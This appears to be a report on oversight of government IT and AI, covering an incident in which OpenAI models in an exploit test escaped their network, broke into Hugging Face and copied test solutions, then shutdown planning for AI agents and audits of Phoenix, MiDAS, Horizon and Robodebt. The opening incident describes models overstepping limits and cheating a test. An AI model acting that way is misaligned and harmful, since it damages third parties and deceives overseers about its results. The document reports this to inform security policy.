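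In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, with the usual safeguards loosened and no intended access to the internet. Nextgov's *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out* (2026) reports that the models had access to only a few services, but discovered that one of these had a flaw nobody knew about. They exploited it and worked their way across OpenAI's research network to a machine with an internet connection. They identified Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, as a possible source of material related to the test. They then broke in using stolen credentials and more previously unknown flaws, and copied test solutions from a live database.

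Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI identified its models as the source. It counted thousands of actions over one weekend. OpenAI said all available evidence suggested that the models were trying to complete the test and were not deliberately trying to harm Hugging Face. For a security policy, they were still agents that had gone far beyond their task. MeriTalk called the break-in the first known cyberattack by autonomous AI.

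FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, spoke about the case at a conference on July 23. Some companies had told FedRAMP that they lacked the resources to fix a known, exploitable, internet-facing flaw within days. Waterman replied, "I don't want you in the federal marketplace." He added that such companies should not sell their software to anyone.

His argument is strong for known flaws. Once a flaw is public, attackers can look for every service that still has it, and a model that can find new flaws can presumably exploit published ones even faster. But patching alone would not have stopped this break-in, because the models used flaws that nobody knew about. Faster detection and tighter limits on what each credential could open would probably have helped more. A Class C provider that checks its systems every three days could check on Friday evening and not again until Monday evening, after an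 attack like this one was over.

Small suppliers may also struggle to keep engineers on call, and a hurried patch can break a service that agencies need. Waterman announced no new penalties. FedRAMP has said it will revoke the certificates of providers that don't follow the new rules, but a provider that misses one deadline and gives a good reason may still be following them.

### Switching the system off

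Several authorities can make an agency stop using an AI system. The authorizing official can withdraw approval, OMB's policy requires agencies to stop high-impact uses that don't comply, and FedRAMP can revoke the certificate of the underlying service. An agency may also have to stop for reasons unrelated to how well the system works, as when agencies had to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies therefore need a shutdown plan even for a system that has never caused trouble.

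None of these authorities is likely to be available at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, so the agency can let the security officer on duty stop the leave agent immediately. It can require the authorizing official's approval to restart the agent, because a mistaken restart could reopen a leak, which is worse than the disruption to office work from a mistaken stop. If the contract includes GSA's clause, the officer can stop the agent without first proving a fault.

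The officer should disable the agent's accounts on the database and the mail server. Telling the model to stop would be unreliable, because it may be following an attacker's instructions. The officer also has to preserve evidence. According to Inside Privacy's summary of its guidance, CISA recommends saving data from a computer's memory, which disappears when the power goes off, before installing patches. For an AI agent, the evidence also includes the conversations, the documents it read, its instructions and the model version. The agency should then complete its report on possible intruders within 72 hours of the flaw's addition to the catalog.

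Sometimes a partial shutdown is enough. The office could stop the agent from proposing corrections but let it keep drafting replies, with a specialist reading each one before it goes out. Disconnecting a system from the public internet can also give the agency more time, because CISA's deadlines are longer for systems that outsiders cannot reach.

A human resources office still has to answer its employees when its leave agent is shut off, whereas New York City could replace its business chatbot with a notice. Suppose the agent handles 300 emails a day and a specialist needs six minutes to answer each one without it. Answering them all would take 30 hours of work a day, or nearly four full-time jobs. If the office has kept only two specialists, they can answer about 160 emails a day, and the backlog grows by 140. The plan should say which requests come first, such as medical leave that begins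 this week, and which employees from other teams can help. The leave program can keep running because it does not depend on the agent.

A benefits agency can tolerate less delay, since an applicant may need the money to pay this month's rent. It has to keep enough staff on its phone line and maintain a form that applicants can complete without the chatbot. An agency can test its plan by switching the system off for one ordinary working day and counting the requests still unanswered that evening.

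## Audits of failed government IT projects

When an agency has not prepared for a failure, a public auditor often has to work out what went wrong. Most governments have an audit office that reports to the legislature rather than to the officials it examines. Its staff can demand records, interview employees and test a system themselves, as auditors did with the MyCity and Canadian tax chatbots. They publish their findings and may return to check whether anything has changed.

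Audits generally cannot stop a project. Michigan's constitution provides for "post audits", which take place after the fact, according to an annual report from the Michigan Office of the Auditor General. An audited agency must submit, within 60 days, a plan for following the recommendations (Michigan Office of the Auditor General, 2026). The state's internal audit office then has 30 days to accept the plan or ask for more work. The agency can keep running the system during this process.

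After a disaster, a government can also set up a public inquiry. In the United Kingdom, the chair of a statutory inquiry can compel people to testify and hand over documents, but cannot rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025).

### Canada's Phoenix pay system

In 2009, the Canadian government began replacing the 40-year-old system that paid its 290,000 employees. The department in charge, Public Services and Procurement Canada, hired IBM to adapt commercial payroll software and named the result Phoenix. The government expected to save C$70 million a year, largely by replacing about 1,200 pay advisors' jobs with 550 positions at a new center in Miramichi, New Brunswick. The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) called the project "an incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight".

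In 2012, IBM estimated that building and introducing Phoenix would cost C$274 million, but the approved budget was C$155 million. The executives running the project removed or deferred more than 100 pay functions, including retroactive pay, instead of asking for more money. They planned to add the important functions only after all 101 departments and agencies had switched to Phoenix.

The department had listed 984 functions that Phoenix needed at launch. The auditors reviewed 111 of them and found that 30 were missing. Of the other 81, about 16 had failed the department's tests, and nobody had retested them. About two in five of the reviewed functions were therefore missing or had failed testing. The department also never tested Phoenix as a whole.

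Public Services and Procurement Canada had planned to pilot the Phoenix pay system in one department, but its executives canceled the pilot in June 2015 because the system had major defects and rescheduling would have delayed the launch. The same defects should have kept them from launching Phoenix in 101 departments.

The executives also knew that the pay center was overloaded. They had given its 460 advisors 92,000 employee files, or 200 each, and learned in July 2015 that an advisor could handle only about 150. They still planned to transfer another 92,000 files because they assumed Phoenix would let each advisor handle 400.

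The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which oversees government spending and employment, had hired the consulting firm Gartner to assess whether departments were ready for the Phoenix pay system. On February 11, 2016, 13 days before the launch, Gartner warned that Phoenix might not pay people accurately because nobody had fully tested it. It recommended starting with a few departments that had simple pay rules and running the old system alongside the new one to compare results. The Phoenix executives did not consider these recommendations before the launch.

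The Phoenix executives had a more favorable review from another firm, S.i. Systems, which concluded that Phoenix was ready. However, the executives had authority over the reviewers, helped write their questions and approved the list of interviewees, all of whom worked on the project. The reviewers still raised significant concerns about security and the lack of tested contingency plans, but their conclusion did not reflect these concerns. The deputy minister, the department's most senior civil servant, received information about the project only from the same executives and had no independent source that could have contradicted them.

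Canada's Phoenix pay system went live in February and April 2016. About 51% of employees had errors in the pay issued on April 19, 2017, up from 30% a year earlier. By the end of June, overpayments and underpayments totaled more than C$520 million. The department responsible took four months to recognize a serious problem and about another year to understand it better, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems*. CFRA's *A working pay system is years away, audit says* put the expected repair cost at C$540 million, about three and a half times the software budget. That estimate did not include everything needed to make Phoenix work properly.

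Payroll calculations have definite right answers, so the department could have found many of these errors by comparing Phoenix's results with the old system's. It was unwilling to spend the time and money to do so. The Secretariat accepted the auditors' recommendation of mandatory independent reviews for government-wide projects. In November 2018, the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts followed up on the audit in *Report 1, Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System*, when employees had been paid through Phoenix for more than two years.

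### Michigan's fraud findings

In 2013, Michigan introduced the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which decided who qualified for unemployment benefits and who had committed fraud. Government Technology reported that between October 2013 and August 2015, MiDAS could find people guilty of fraud without any employee looking at the case, and that it re-examined claims from as early as 2007. The state demanded that those found guilty repay the benefits, plus a penalty of up to four times that amount.

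State auditors reported in February 2016 that judges had upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016). In other kinds of cases, judges sided with the unemployment agency 21% of the time. The backlog of appeals had reached more than 26,000 in April 2015. The agency said it generally agreed with the audit and added that the servers of its computer system, MiDAS, had not been breached, though this had no bearing on whether the system's fraud accusations were true.

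An appeal also helps only people who know they need one. The auditors found that the agency had never notified many of the people it accused (Michigan Public, 2016). A second audit, in April, found that the agency needed to explain its accusations better (FOX 17, *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings*, 2016).

The 8% figure could have exaggerated the problem, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The agency's own review of cases that nobody had appealed is better evidence. The Associated Press (2017) reported an error rate of 93% in the first batch of 22,427 cases. (This figure came from a review that a congressman had requested, although Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) credits it to the state auditor.) The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes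 review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gave the complete results in August 2017.

| Who made the original fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |

Most of the 85% of people in the first group whose fraud findings were reversed had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported partway through the review that only 5% of reversals involved no overpayment. MiDAS was therefore much better at detecting overpayments than at judging intent. Fraud requires intent, and the records MiDAS used gave little evidence of it.

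It also misread some wages because employers reported pay by the quarter, while people claimed benefits by the week. A worker who earned all her wages in April and lost her job in May could look as if she was still working while collecting benefits in June.

Investigators seem to have made the findings more accurate, but the agency still reversed 44% of the cases they had seen. Part of the difference in accuracy may come from how the agency chose which cases to refer to them. The result is still a warning to any agency that relies on a person to check accusations generated by a computer, because that person starts with a file already marked as suspicious.

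The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. In January 2024, a court approved a further $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). Some of the people accused of fraud had lost homes or gone bankrupt while they waited. Lawyers found that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for the accusations.

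MiDAS remained in use for years after the automatic findings ended. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) told auditors that the system's age and the agency's dependence on its vendor had made it harder to respond to necessary changes. The replacement did not go live until November 9, 2026 (Briscoe, 2026, *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*). Another part of Michigan's government has begun using AI to help process food-aid cases, a decision Route Fifty compared with MiDAS.

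### The Post Office's Horizon system

Postmasters run most British post offices under contract and can be held liable for money missing from their branches. From 1999, the Post Office required them to keep their accounts on Horizon, a system from the technology company Fujitsu. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the rollout that Horizon could show losses that had never happened.

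Postmasters began to complain about Horizon almost immediately. The Post Office kept insisting that the system's data was accurate, and between 2000 and 2013 it used that data to prosecute people for theft, fraud and false accounting. Courts wrongly convicted many hundreds, and the Post Office held thousands more responsible for losses that did not exist. By mid-2025, about 10,000 people were eligible claimants in the compensation schemes.

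A group of about 555 claimants took the Post Office to court, and in December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled on Horizon's reliability. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment* explains why a postmaster would have found it so hard to prove that the computer was wrong:

- Horizon had no way to record that a postmaster disputed a figure. Postmasters had to phone a helpline instead.
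- They could see their transaction logs for only 42 days, later extended to 60.
- The Post Office could request a record of the keys pressed in a branch, but only through Fujitsu, and postmasters could not get it at all.
- Fujitsu could change a branch's accounts without the postmaster knowing. It kept no logs of this access before 2009, and until 2015 the logs showed only who had logged on and off.

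The judge found that Fujitsu had probably used this access about once a day over Horizon's lifetime. He concluded that the original version "was not remotely robust". According to Computer Weekly, he called the Post Office's position "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the Earth is flat".

The Post Office skipped a basic step of assurance when it accepted a claim of reliability without independent evidence. It had evidence against the claim from thousands of branches, but it treated each complaint as a problem with the postmaster. An agency can make the same mistake with a chatbot if it blames every complaint on how the user asked the question.

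The judge thought the current version of Horizon far more robust than the earlier ones, but the inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, has since heard evidence that this view may no longer be wholly justified. Williams has yet to publish his detailed findings on what people at Fujitsu and the Post Office knew. In July, he wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026) that the remaining five volumes were some months from completion, partly because he must let those he criticizes respond first. The government schemes had paid about £1.628 billion by June 2026, according to BTW Media's *Fujitsu, Horizon and the supplier record behind a public accounting scandal*.

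### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Better testing could have caught the errors in Phoenix and Horizon. Australia's Robodebt scheme was illegal even though it mostly worked as its designers intended.

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's welfare agency compared the incomes people had reported while on benefits with annual figures from the tax office. When the two did not match, it asked people to explain the difference, sometimes years later. If they could not, it often divided their annual income evenly across the year and used the result to calculate a debt.

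Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a tax year, then lost her job and received benefits for the second half. The agency would divide A$26,000 by the year's 26 fortnights and conclude that she had earned A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was on benefits and had declared none of it. In fact she had earned nothing in those fortnights and had reported this correctly.

The software calculated average income correctly, so it would have passed a test against its specification. But benefits legally depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, which an average could not show. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law. In rulings in 2017, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals found that such debts had no legal basis. The agency did not challenge the rulings in court, where a judge would have had to decide the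 question publicly, and it continued to send out debt notices.

In November 2019, the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was invalid. In May 2020, it agreed to refund about 470,000 debts, worth A$721 million. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It also found that departments had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, during a 2017 investigation of the scheme. The power to demand records may not help an investigator obtain a legal opinion they don't know exists.

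A lawyer needs to confirm that a system's rules are legal before an agency tests whether the system follows them. A lawyer could have read Robodebt's income-averaging formula in a minute. A language model that assesses income may have no formula to read, and it could average one applicant's wages but not another's.

### Faults that recur

None of these four systems used a language model, so the effects of AI in this table are inferences from how such models work.

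| Fault | Where it occurred | Effect of AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or failed tests | Phoenix | Worse | A model can pass a test and later fail the same question |
| Ignored warnings | All four | Unchanged | Managers can dismiss a warning about any system |
| Nobody with the full picture in charge | Phoenix | Unchanged | The agency still has to name someone and give that person independent advice |
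| Dependence on the supplier | Horizon, MiDAS | Mostly worse | The agency usually cannot inspect the model, although it may find another model to replace it |
| No workable appeal | Horizon, MiDAS | Worse | It is harder to show why a model reached its answer |
| Unclear notices | MiDAS | Easier to fix | A model can draft a plain letter for an employee to check |
| An unlawful rule | Robodebt | Worse | Nobody may have written the rule down |

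Ignored warnings are the most common fault in the table, and new technology does little to fix this. A language model could sort thousands of helpline calls and identify postmasters in different towns who were reporting the same unexplained loss, which would have been useful in 2001. But senior people at the Post Office already knew, or should have known, that Horizon made errors, so a better summary of the complaints might not have changed their decisions.

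Dependence on a supplier is harder to classify. Phoenix's developers had customized commercial payroll software so heavily that even upgrading it would have been complex. An agency with a good set of test questions can replace a chatbot's model much more easily. But if the agency has to explain a particular answer, the supplier may be less able to help than Fujitsu was, because a model's answer can't be traced to a faulty line of code.

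Appeals become more important as the other safeguards weaken. A person flagged for fraud by MiDAS could in principle ask which wages the computer had counted and in which weeks. If a language model flags someone as a likely fraudster, its written explanation may not give the real reason for the flag. An agency can reduce this problem by acting on a flag only after an employee has established the overpayment and the intent from documents that the accused person can see and dispute.

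### Audits of government AI

Audits of AI have so far dealt more with how agencies manage it than with whether it gives correct answers. In June 2021, GAO published an accountability framework for AI, with questions and audit procedures for each of 31 practices in governance, data, performance and monitoring. Under performance, for example, an auditor checks whether the agency has defined measures of success and tested the system against them. GAO wrote the framework before chatbots became common, so it does not cover how many questions an auditor should ask a language model or how to attack one.

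In July 2025, GAO reported that generative AI uses at 11 agencies had grown from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. Officials told GAO they struggled to comply with existing policies, find enough technical staff and money, and keep their own rules up to date. These are early versions of some of Phoenix's problems, although GAO had not found a comparable failure.

In January 2026, GAO reported that four large buyers (the Defense Department, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration) were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, and recommended that they start. For example, an office that learns a vendor will not share its test results could record this and save the next office months of negotiation.

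The UK's National Audit Office surveyed 87 government bodies for a report published in March 2024. It found that 37% had deployed AI, typically for only one or two purposes, and 70% were piloting or planning uses, with some bodies in both groups. A year later, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee examined obstacles to adopting AI and reported that an estimated 28% of central government's systems were outdated. By January 2025, departments had published only 33 records of the algorithms they used.

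AI that works well in a demonstration can still fail when it depends on outdated systems. Some of MiDAS's errors came from data the state had carried over from its previous system. An AI model that used the same kind of records would make the same errors.

Agencies carry out audit recommendations slowly compared with how fast AI systems change. In most years, GAO has counted between 70% and 80% of its recommendations as carried out within four years. By then, a recommendation to fix one chatbot's answers could be obsolete because the model has changed, while a recommendation to test every new version would still be useful. Problems that don't involve AI can also persist after an audit. Nearly four years after the April 2016 audit of Michigan's unemployment agency, a follow-up found that the agency was still mishandling phone calls, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Hello?* (2020).

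### Successful projects that nobody audited

Auditors and inquiries tend to choose projects that have gone badly, so the faults they find may be common in successful projects too. Suppose that 20 of 100 government projects fail, and that 18 of those 20 skipped important tests. If 72 of the 80 successful projects also skipped them, the share is 90% in both groups, and skipping tests does not help predict failure. Nobody has published figures on how often successful projects comparable to Phoenix had the same faults.

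Consultants often warn managers of large projects about critical risks, and managers who stopped for every such warning might never launch a system. Gartner's report on Phoenix stands out in hindsight partly because its prediction came true.

Some evidence in the audits does not depend on this comparison. The Canadian auditors traced some of the growth in pay errors to particular functions that the executives had removed, such as retroactive pay. That finding holds however many other projects survived similar cuts, because the auditors could follow what happened in this one. Michigan's review also covered the fraud findings that nobody had appealed in the period, not only the scandalous ones. GAO and the National Audit Office surveyed agencies without waiting for them to fail, but they measured use and management more than results. To find out which safeguards matter most for AI, auditors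 would have to pick a random sample of systems at launch, record which steps each agency had skipped, and count the harm a year later.

An agency can decide whether a pilot is worthwhile without waiting for that study. Suppose a six-month pilot of Phoenix had cost C$10 million and postponed C$35 million in expected savings, for a total of C$45 million. Given a repair bill of C$540 million, the pilot would have been worthwhile if it lowered the chance of such a failure by more than about eight percentage points. The executives had just canceled a pilot because critical functions did not work, so they had good reason to expect a much larger reduction.
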